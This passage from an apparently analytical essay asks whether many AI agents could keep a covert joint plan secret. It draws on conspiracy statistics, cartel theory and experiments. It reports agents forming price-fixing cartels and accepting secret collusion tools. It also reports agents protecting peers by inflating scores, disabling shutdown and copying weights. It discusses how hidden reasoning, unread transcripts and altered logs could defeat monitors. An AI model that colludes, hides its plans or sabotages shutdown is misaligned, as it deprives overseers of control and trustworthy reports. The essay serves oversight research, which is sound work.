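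Another objection, which Hagen takes from the philosopher M Dentith, is that no conspirator exposed any of the three scandals. Edward Snowden, for instance, discovered the surveillance programme but did not help plan it. Hagen replies on Grimes's behalf that the people who exposed the scandals were at least insiders. For AI agents, this means N should include every agent that could notice the plan, whether or not it takes part.

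Hagen also doubts that a leak always defeats a conspiracy. People have confessed to a part in famous assassinations without convincing the authorities, and many such confessions are plainly false. An overseer of AI agents likewise has to find a disclosure, believe it and act on it. Wijk and colleagues describe a hack that went on for days even though the OpenAI agents had discussed their plans in reasoning that the company could read. The philosopher David Coady points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only for a while. If agents want to fool an automated scorer, exposure may come too late if the company has already acted on the score.

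These objections largely undermine Grimes's numerical threshold, but they don't affect the simpler point that a small risk of each individual leaking adds up quickly as the group grows. That point depends on a different assumption, that leaks are independent events, which Grimes's later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* states explicitly.

### Copies do not leak independently

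Seven hundred instances of one model share the same weights, so if one tends to report misconduct, the others probably do too. Among people, one person's silence is weak evidence that the next will stay silent, because they differ in conscience, temper and debts.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a whole model family (closely related models from one developer) is a type whose instances each disclose with probability 5%. Otherwise, no instance ever discloses. A single instance still discloses with probability 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, as before, but the probability that at least one instance in a large group discloses is now very different.

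| Number of agents | Chance of a leak if independent | Chance of a leak with a shared disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.9% |
| 700 | 97% | 10% |

A leak is practically certain if the 700 agents are of the disclosing kind and impossible if they are of the silent kind. Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore about which kind the family is, and adding agents doesn't reduce it. The expected number of leaks is 3.5 in both columns, but when the agents share a disposition, there are about 35 leaks one time in ten and none the rest of the time.

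More generally, if q is a disclosure rate that all the instances share but an outsider does not know, then

P(at least one disclosure) = 1 − E[(1 − q)^N],

where E is the average over the possible values of q. For a given average rate, this is never higher than the figure for independent members. A shared disposition can therefore only help a group to keep its secret, provided that the average stays the same.

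The 10% chance of a leak assumes that instances of the quieter kind never disclose the plan. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosing it, the chance of a leak among 700 would be about 55%. A rate of exactly zero seems unlikely across many situations, because tasks, contexts and random draws differ between instances, but it is easier to believe in a single narrow situation.

Mixing models makes a plan harder to keep secret. If the 700 agents came in equal numbers from five unrelated model families, each with its own 10% chance of being the kind that discloses the plan, the chance of a leak would rise to 41%. Real families may be less independent, because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods.

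In the July 2026 case, METR found no evidence that any of about 1,200 agents had tried to warn a human, although *The Hugging Face Incident* quotes three that considered it. By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05 when p is close to 3/n. If the 1,200 agents acted independently, the limit on the probability that any one of them would try to warn a human is about 0.25%.

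Even at a disclosure rate of 0.25%, another 700 agents would have an 83% chance of at least one disclosure. But the rule of three assumes 1,200 independent trials, and these agents were related and were reading the same message board. In the example with two kinds of family, 1,200 silent instances would be almost conclusive evidence that this family was the silent kind, at least in that situation, but the 10% chance would still apply to the next family. For predicting what other models will do, the 1,200 agents may be worth little more than one observation, which is too few for the rule of three to set a useful limit.

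### Where agents have it easier than people, and where they don't

Shared dispositions also make it easier to find partners. A person recruiting a colleague has to guess how the colleague will react, but an instance of a model has good evidence of how a copy of itself will react. A monitor built from the same model might also let the agents' plan pass, because it shares their dispositions. This is a reason to use an unrelated model as the monitor, even a somewhat weaker one.

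The effect of speed is harder to judge. At Grimes's FBI rate, a secret shared by 700 people would have a 15% chance of exposure over a year but only 0.3% over a week. Agents can finish a substantial plan within a week, but an agent may take thousands of actions in that time, and any of them could give the plan away. Elapsed time is therefore the wrong measure of its risk of a slip. Speed does reduce the time an overseer has to notice a slip and respond.

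A large group of agents produces more text than people can read, but this helps hide a plan only if most of the agents are careful not to disclose it. Suppose each transcript has a 1% chance of being read by an overseer. If 35 of the 700 transcripts disclose the plan, the overseer has about a 30% chance of reading at least one of them. If the agents reason about the plan openly and all 700 disclose it, the chance is 99.9%. An AI monitor can read every transcript, and volume then matters mainly because more transcripts produce more false alarms for people to check.

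Whether agents can keep a plan secret depends a great deal on whether they keep writing down what they are planning. An agent's chain of thought can show overseers the plan, whereas a human conspirator can think without leaving a record. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* says that reading the chain of thought misses some misbehaviour, and warns that the opportunity to monitor it may be fragile. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor in this way as developers scale them up.

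Overseers cannot rely only on reading the messages that agents send one another. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some but not all pairs of models can pass on confidential information in messages that a monitor has approved. Logs of actions are more robust because agents must act to change anything in the world, and a log records what they did, even if it doesn't show why. However, logs protect the overseer only as long as the agents can't alter them.

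Overseers can also question an AI agent repeatedly without it remembering earlier interviews, which a detective can't do with a human suspect. A developer that has kept an instance's context can restart it from the same point as often as it likes and ask the same question or a different one. These trials are independent because the weights and the context are fixed and only the random draw differs. If an instance admits the plan in only 1% of such interviews, 500 of them have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one admission. The developer can therefore get as many independent chances of an admission as it wants from one captured member, instead of having to question hundreds.

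The method fails if the instance never admits to the plan. It also has the weakness that Hagen found in human confessions, since a model questioned repeatedly may admit to a plot that never existed. If innocent instances also confess in 1% of interviews, the confession rate in the 500 interviews is not evidence of a plot. The developer has to put the same questions to instances that it knows have no plan, and check whether the suspects confess more often or give details that can be confirmed in the logs.

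## Why partners would stick to the plan

A price-fixer whose partner cheats cannot sue, because courts do not enforce illegal agreements. Similarly, agents with a covert plan cannot complain to their developer without revealing the plan, and each may do better by breaking the agreement or informing on the others than by keeping to it.

Partners might keep to the plan anyway for one of three reasons. They may expect to deal with one another again, so that cheating now would hurt them later. They may share a disposition to stick to the plan, as copies of one model might. Or they may be willing to help one another even when it leaves them worse off. An overseer needs to know which reason applies, because a change that removes one may not affect the others. For instance, agents that cooperate out of self-interest should stop when they learn that they will never meet again, while copies with a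 shared disposition may continue.

### When cheating does not pay

Economists learned why self-interested partners stick to a plan by studying cartels. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that a cartel's main difficulty is detecting members that secretly cut their prices. A member that offers a discount to a few large customers may win a lot of business before its partners notice their lost sales, which they may then blame on a fall in demand. Cheating is much easier to detect when a government opens sealed bids in public and names every bidder. Stigler concluded that collusion works best against buyers who fully report the prices they are offered. Openness creates the same problem for overseers of AI agents, since a log or scoreboard that every agent can read also lets partners check on one another.

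Detection deters cheating only if a punishment follows. Suppose that firms set prices round after round, and that if one of them cheats, they all compete from then on. Let D be a firm's profit in a round when it defects, C its profit when everyone colludes, and N its profit when everyone competes. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. For an agent that cares about all rounds equally, δ is simply the probability that there will be another round. Colluding for good is worth C/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth D now plus δN/(1 − δ) later. Colluding is therefore at least as good as cheating if

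δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With D = 75, C = 50 and N = 30, δ must be at least 25/45, or about 0.56. If δ is 0.5, colluding is worth 100 and cheating 105. If δ is 0.6, colluding is worth 125 and cheating 120. A 56% chance of another round means the partners expect about 2.25 rounds in all, so colluding can be worthwhile even if they expect to interact only a few times.

Slow detection makes the condition harder to meet. If the partners react only after k rounds of cheating, the cheater earns D in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

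| Rounds of cheating before partners react | Smallest δ that sustains collusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.94 |

The calculation also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If everyone knows, no punishment can follow cheating in the last round, so everyone cheats then. Partners then have no reason to stick to the plan in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Partners who follow this reasoning back to the start never collude, though people often cooperate until near the end.

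The meaning of "profit" is less obvious for a language-model agent, since an instance doesn't keep the money it earns. In the experiments below, profit is the score or bank balance that the agent is instructed to increase. An instance that stops running when its task ends won't suffer in later rounds for cheating, unless it cares what happens to other instances. Repeated dealings should therefore keep a few long-running agents to the plan better than thousands of short-lived ones.

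### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

In 2022, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that several superintelligent systems would not necessarily collude. Many AI safety researchers have assumed that they would, which would make it useless to have one check another. Drexler adapted the argument from a section of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* and repeats it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He writes that collusion is easier when there are few systems, when they resemble one another, when they can communicate freely, when they interact repeatedly and can see one another's actions, and when the plan can survive a few defections. Designers can reverse each of these conditions, and Drexler thinks they would often have practical reasons to do so.

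They can, for example, use systems with different training, abilities and objectives. Drexler points out that a varied group of proposers and critics should also give better answers. Systems with different objectives can still make a deal, because both can gain by cooperating against a third party unless whatever one gains the other loses. But a single refusal can expose the deal. When a critic doubted that larger numbers of systems help, Drexler replied that deliberate diversity "can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment".

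Copies of one model are the hardest case for Drexler, because a copy that expects the others to choose as it does will expect them to abandon the plan if it does. He accepts that copies may support one another's deceptions, and he recommends that designers treat any number of copies as a single source of information. Checking the copies' work then requires an unrelated model that is good enough to do it, which a developer may not have if its best model is well ahead of the rest.

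Designers can also control what each system knows and whom it can reach. A system that doesn't know who will review its answer, or how many reviewers there are, has nobody in particular to make a deal with. Knowing from public text how developers oversee models might help a very capable system infer a great deal from a few clues, but that general knowledge does not reveal which reviewer will get today's answer or which question is a test. These limits are harder to keep in practice, because companies give agents email, shared files and internet access to make them more useful.

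Rewards for exposing others raise the gain from defecting. If informing is worth 120 in the earlier example, the smallest δ that sustains collusion rises from 0.56 to 0.78. Rewards also make partners distrust one another. Suppose that ten agents each stand to gain 10 from a plan that fails if anyone informs, and that the first informer gets 6. An agent does better to inform if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that at least one of the others will. The chance reaches 40% if each of the other nine independently has only a 5.5% chance of informing.

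This arithmetic also fails for copies that expect to act alike. If one informs, all ten do, and each gets 0.6 on average, compared with 10 for staying silent. A developer can respond by training the model to report, since training changes every copy's disposition at once. Rewards may also encourage false accusations, so the overseer has to check accusations before rewarding them.

A system that cannot remember who cheated cannot punish anyone, so removing memory is equivalent to setting δ to zero. Drexler suggests applying a fixed model to each problem afresh, so that it makes "history-blind, single-move decisions". Many agents are useful because they work for days and keep notes, but designers could still withhold memory from the reviewers. If a reviewer sees each piece of code with no record of earlier ones, the agent that wrote the code cannot appeal to past favours. Limited memory does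 less against a shared disposition, which is in the weights and survives a reset.

Other critics object to the whole approach, arguing that if very intelligent systems would all gain by cooperating, they will find a way to do so that nobody anticipated. Drexler answers that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem". He claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, which seems right. But this offers little reassurance when companies run many copies of one model on long tasks with shared files, because those agents meet most of his conditions for easy collusion.

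### Agents that set prices

Pricing experiments test most directly whether repeated dealings keep partners to a plan. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs compete by setting prices, and the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut, its rival cut prices too, a punishment nobody had programmed, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Assad and colleagues found that in German local petrol markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software.

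Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran a similar test on a language model in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two GPT-4 agents each priced one product for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes, but could not message its rival. The instructions set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention collusion. Over 21 sessions with each of two prompts, the agents typically charged more than the competitive price. One prompt included the statement that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices under that prompt were lower, but still above the competitive level.

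The agents tended to follow their rival's previous price, as they would if they were rewarding restraint and punishing undercutting. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. This is some evidence that expectations about the rival kept prices up. But an agent that has learned that price wars are generally bad for business might keep its price high even against a rival that would never retaliate, and this would not be a joint plan.

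Later researchers gave agents more ways to collude. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin et al., 2024) found that agents selling several goods divided the market by specialising in different ones. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another directly, and that some models colluded more readily than others.

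The safety testing company Andon Labs runs a more realistic market. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent has $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business, which involves negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. In the Arena version, according to TechFeed, several agents compete in the same place and can trade and send one another emails and money.

Agents in these simulations often propose cartels. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 got all three of its rivals to join an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models had. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, another successor to Opus 4.6, was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable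 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

Keeping to a cartel was harder. In an Arena round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but pseudonyms hid which models they were. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) attributes 11 broken agreements to Opus 5, two to Sol and one to Kimi K3.

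Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers. Suppose the cheapest of the three machines got every customer and open competition removed all profit. Sol's profit from defecting would then be almost three times its profit from colluding, and collusion would require a δ of at least about 0.66. With most of a simulated year still to run, δ should have been well above that, so the threat of a price war should have been enough to deter Sol from undercutting its rivals.

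The contest's incentives may explain why the agents broke their agreements. According to *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company, the prompt for an earlier Arena test, with Claude Mythos Preview, threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. If agents care about their rank, they gain nothing from a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally, but they move up by undercutting the others. Sol finished first, with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, though one round can't show that cheating was the reason. The fourteen breaches also suggest that the agents kept making agreements after earlier ones failed, rather than applying the permanent punishment that the formula assumes.

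The pricing experiments suggest that self-interest can keep partners to a plan when they deal with each other repeatedly, but only weakly. GPT-4 agents kept prices up in a simple market with a visible rival. In the Arena, more capable agents broke their agreements even though they could talk, agree on terms and see the advantages of a cartel.

### Agents that accept secret tools

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) uses two four-player games to test whether agents will enter a covert agreement and then keep to it. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are, often falsely. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge brings a player closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players gather apples from a shared orchard, which stops producing if nobody cleans the river. They can also freeze a neighbour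 for five steps.

The experimenters offered a player one of two tools, either a private channel to one partner or strategic hints that only the pair could see. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. A player that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the four smallest accepted all 500 offers of each. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Acceptance depended heavily on how the offer was worded, as these rates for the private channel show.

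| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | No mention of the game's designer | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Several controls help to explain these choices. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models did not change their answers. When the experimenters offered tools that every player could use, Qwen2.5-72B always accepted and Claude always refused, so only Qwen distinguished fair tools from unfair ones. With neutral wording, however, both models accepted harmless tools less often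 than collusive ones. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an openly unfair offer may still accept the same tool if it is described differently. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were similarly sensitive to wording.

Some agents chose partners poorly. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it asked Claude to be its partner 97% of the time. Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

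Four small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, then played the games. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel challenged claims 31% of the time, compared with 98% before they had it, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. They bluffed only slightly more often, so the gain probably came from letting each other's bluffs pass. Nearly three-quarters of their messages contained a pact not to challenge. Partners who had the hints also challenged less, but this is weaker evidence of an agreement because the hints included an instruction to do so.

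The pacts may have held because the players could see any challenge and had up to 30 games in which to punish a partner that broke a pact. Small models may also go along with whatever message they read last. A tester could separate these explanations by announcing which game would be the last and seeing whether the partners then began to challenge each other.

The acceptance rates are better evidence of a shared disposition. Most are at or near 0% or 100%, so a copy could count on other copies to decide as it does, provided that they read the same wording. That dependence on wording is also a weakness. A passage raising ethical concerns cut acceptance to 16% or less among all eight of the larger models, so an overseer who can add text to the agents' instructions may be able to get a whole group to refuse at once. Models may also treat an offer as part of the game, particularly in a game about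 bluffing, and GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only about half the time when the offer no longer came from the game's designer.

### Agents that protect their peers

Self-interest does not explain why an agent would help a partner that can do nothing for it in return. To test for such help, Yujin Potter and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, routine tasks at a fictional company (*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, 2026). In one task, the agent graded the work of another agent, its peer. Company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a set threshold, and the researchers made sure the peer's work deserved to fail. In another task, the agent had to clear files from a server that held the peer's weights.

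The agent could also read a record of its past dealings with the peer in games that reward cooperation but leave players open to exploitation. The record included a trust score for the peer of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody asked the agent to protect the peer.

All eight models sometimes protected a peer from shutdown by inflating its scores, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. The rate reached 99% in some cases and was generally higher for cooperative peers, although models also protected uncooperative ones. To exclude ordinary leniency, the researchers subtracted the rate at which a model inflated scores when there was no shutdown policy.

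Critics might say that the models were acting out a role the researchers had given them. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that traced earlier findings of shutdown resistance largely to the wording of prompts. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worked on the study, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention peer preservation. The researchers therefore did not request the behaviour, but they may still have hinted at it. An agent that reads about a trusted colleague and then learns that the colleague faces shutdown could easily recognise a familiar story and continue it.

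A follow-up by the same group, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, addresses some of these doubts. The group reproduced the effect in two ordinary agent tools, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, using real servers instead of simulated ones. In 16 runs, agents noticed that the supposed weights file was almost all zeros, and in two of those they also found the script that faked its size, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour. Another control replaces the peer's weights with a customer database to test whether agents are merely reluctant to destroy something valuable. This is a real possibility because the original deletion task did not forbid moving files.

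An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, covered five of the eight models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size sometimes differed, and the rates for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 percentage points away from the original. The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the human and of the AI peer did not differ significantly. The models therefore don't seem to be loyal to AI systems in particular. They may be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, which could equally lead an agent to protect a human its partners meant to deceive.

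An agent that disables a shutdown mechanism because the story seems to call for it has still disabled it, so role-played behaviour can be harmful. But role-play does limit what the behaviour can predict about agents in other situations. More reasoning had no consistent effect in the replication. It increased copying of the peer's weights in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. When Kimi K2.5 did protect the peer, its chain of thought nearly always mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a reason for going ahead, so confusion about the task is an unlikely explanation.

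These experiments are evidence that agents will help peers against instructions, but much weaker evidence that they will do so when they have something to lose. The agent usually gave up nothing by inflating a score or copying a file. In one scenario, the researchers told agents either that the company would retrain or replace evaluators who broke its policy, or that nobody was monitoring them. Some models protected the peer more when they believed nobody was monitoring them, which suggests that their willingness depended partly on what they risked. The peer also did not ask for help or do anything in return, so the two had no joint plan to keep. The OpenAI agents of July 2026, some of which gave up their own task for the group, are a better test of whether agents will make sacrifices for a shared plan.

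## Dividing the work and carrying it across many agents

To carry out a joint plan, agents have to split the goal into parts, assign them, track who has done what, combine the results and settle conflicts. Instances also end, so each has to leave its successor a written record of what it has learned. Developers now ask teams of agents to do all this openly, and how well those teams do is a guide to what a covert group could manage.

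### Why copies get in one another's way

Agents that want to act alike benefit from having the same favourites, but agents that want to divide work have to choose differently. Suppose that ten agents each pick one of ten tasks at random, without seeing what the others pick. They cover all ten tasks with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04%, and on average they leave 35% of the tasks untouched. Covering n tasks by random picks takes, on average,

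n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

agents, which is about 29 for ten tasks and 281 for sixty.

This gets worse when agents favour the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In another, agents managing job queues sent 2.4 million requests to a system with limited capacity, which accepted 117 of them.

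A shared list on which agents claim tasks prevents them from duplicating work. It also greatly reduces communication, because 1,000 agents can each check one list instead of coordinating across 499,500 pairs.

### What permitted teams have done

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

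Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. The platform links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement or look up which pieces were ready to work on. Anthropic found this particularly helpful for offsetting the agents' degrading memory.

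The log of the run shows the agents handing work to each other and checking it. On the tenth day, one agent gave another a step that the first expected to take weeks. The second agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another caught the error by computing a case that the first had only argued for.

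*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me. One lead and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output tokens (the units of text a model writes) and a proof one-seventh as long. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in an ordinary database. No researcher steered them, though the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left. The main problem was hardware. When agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart, so each of the 1,000 agents got its own machine.

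The team started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The run is therefore better evidence that agents can track and assemble the parts of a very large job than that they can break down a goal unaided.

People did more of the organising at Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the work comprised 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) lists 34 noteworthy places where the published argument did not work as written, so the team also had to repair the argument it was using as its plan.

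Mathematics suits large teams because Lean checks each part separately, and an agent can use a proved statement without knowing how another agent proved it. Software is often harder to divide into independent parts. In early 2026, with minimal supervision, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks building a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 for each agent, so the agents had to carry the work from one session to the next many times. Anthropic reports that dividing the work was trivial while there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one large task.

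In Anthropic's game-building experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. All the games were bad, but how well the agents coordinated differed between models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because the agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real work on shared files.

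### How teams fail

In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents did worse than one agent given the same programming work. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each added agent cut the success rate by about a third, and if that continued, ten agents would succeed less than 3% of the time. The thousand-agent proof shows that this decline does not continue for every kind of work, though those agents used a newer model and their task divided much more cleanly into separate parts.

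Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types in 2025. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives one breakdown of their results:

| Kind of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Poor specification, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop | about 42% |
| Misalignment between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions | about 37% |
| Faulty checking, or stopping too early | the remaining 21% or so |

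Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, considers failures between agents the hardest to fix. Rewriting instructions can clear up a vague role, but it does not help an agent that misjudges what its partner needs to know. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes one such failure, in which a coding convention lay on the boundary between two agents' work and neither took responsibility for it.

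Agents also agree too easily. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and found that in 32.8% of them, agents converged on an answer without verifying it. Anthropic tested the same weakness by giving four agents a shared set of facts that favoured the wrong option, and giving each decisive fact to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%.

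Conflicts between members can be worse than mistakes. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

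### Telling a group from a crowd

Many agents can succeed without working together, simply because they make many attempts. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents working independently found 21. But the agents with the forum used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the code that the independent agents were told to search. Within that code, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

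*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for coordination in the agents' behaviour instead of their results. Its measure builds on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two people each toss a coin, an observer who wants to know whether the coins match learns nothing from seeing only one of them and has to see both. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy. The opposite is redundancy, as with two thermometers in the same room, where the second only repeats the first.

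For every pair of agents, Riedl takes the information that their current moves give about their next moves and splits it into four parts:

total = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic

If the synergistic part is positive, what the pair does next depends on how their moves combine, so studying the two agents separately would predict it less well. Riedl compares the result with data in which he has shuffled which agent made which move or shifted the agents' records in time. If the synergy is just as high in the altered data, it is not evidence of coordination.

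He applied this to a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten agents that all reason alike can never reach a target of 305. If they all say 30, the total is 300, and if they all say 31, it is 310. To reach 305, some agents have to change their number while the others keep theirs.

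Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The first gave agents only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy appeared in all three conditions, but the guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in the third. Agents in that condition also differed most consistently from one another, as if each had settled into a role.

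The instruction did not significantly change how often groups won. Across the conditions, groups with more synergy and more redundancy did better, but neither predicted success by itself. Riedl interprets this to mean that members of an effective group contribute different things towards the same goal.

In this form, the measure is of little use for investigating a single suspicious group. On one of the tests, only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, and the evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Synergy is also not the same as a joint plan, since Riedl notes that much simpler learning systems can show it. His experiment does show that agents can adjust to one another when public feedback is their only channel, and that adding one instruction can change how they do so.

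### What carries over to covert work

An agent that can split a permitted goal into parts can also split a forbidden one, because it does this in its own reasoning and the skill is the same. It can also check a finished part if it has access to it. A group may also lose little by having no named leader. In the game-building experiment, Anthropic tried assigning teams fixed roles and appointing one agent as chief executive, and neither made much difference. But the thousand-agent team did have a lead, so very large groups may depend more on one.

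Agents coordinate better when they settle the details in advance. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that each played one role with agents that first wrote a program covering every role. The single-role agents did significantly worse, even when paired with copies of themselves, because their unwritten strategies often didn't fit together. Being copies of one model therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will divide a task sensibly. One copy can write out the whole plan, but it then has to get the plan to the others.

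Secrecy hampers tracking the most. Overseers could see everything that kept the thousand agents organised, and they had a classifier check each command before it ran and a monitor review each action afterwards. A covert group that keeps such a database creates a complete record of its plan. Without one, it can duplicate work by sending 281 agents at random to cover sixty tasks. This is practical when copies are cheap to run, but each additional agent might give the plan away. Duplication also works only if the tasks are independent. When one step depends on another, an agent has to know that the earlier step is finished, and it may have to infer this from changes in the work itself.

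Handover has the same difficulty. A new instance has no record of how far the plan has got. If leaving notes is too risky, the plan has to fit within the life of a single instance or start again with each new one. Conflicts are also harder for covert partners to end. The agents that ended their conflicts in Anthropic's experiment often did so by writing open apologies and asking a human to step in, which would expose a covert plan.

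Current agents should therefore find a covert plan easiest when it has many separate parts that each agent can finish and check alone, and hardest when it is long and its parts depend on one another. An unmonitored shared record removes much of this difference in difficulty. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 had a message board, and Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says this made them more capable because they could use exploits that other agents had posted there.

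## Plans that involve humans

A human partner can pass an identity check, sign a lease or collect a package, which agents cannot easily do. A person can also remember a plan after every agent instance that discussed it has ended. Agents and people could share a covert plan in three ways, and the agents would need different abilities for each.

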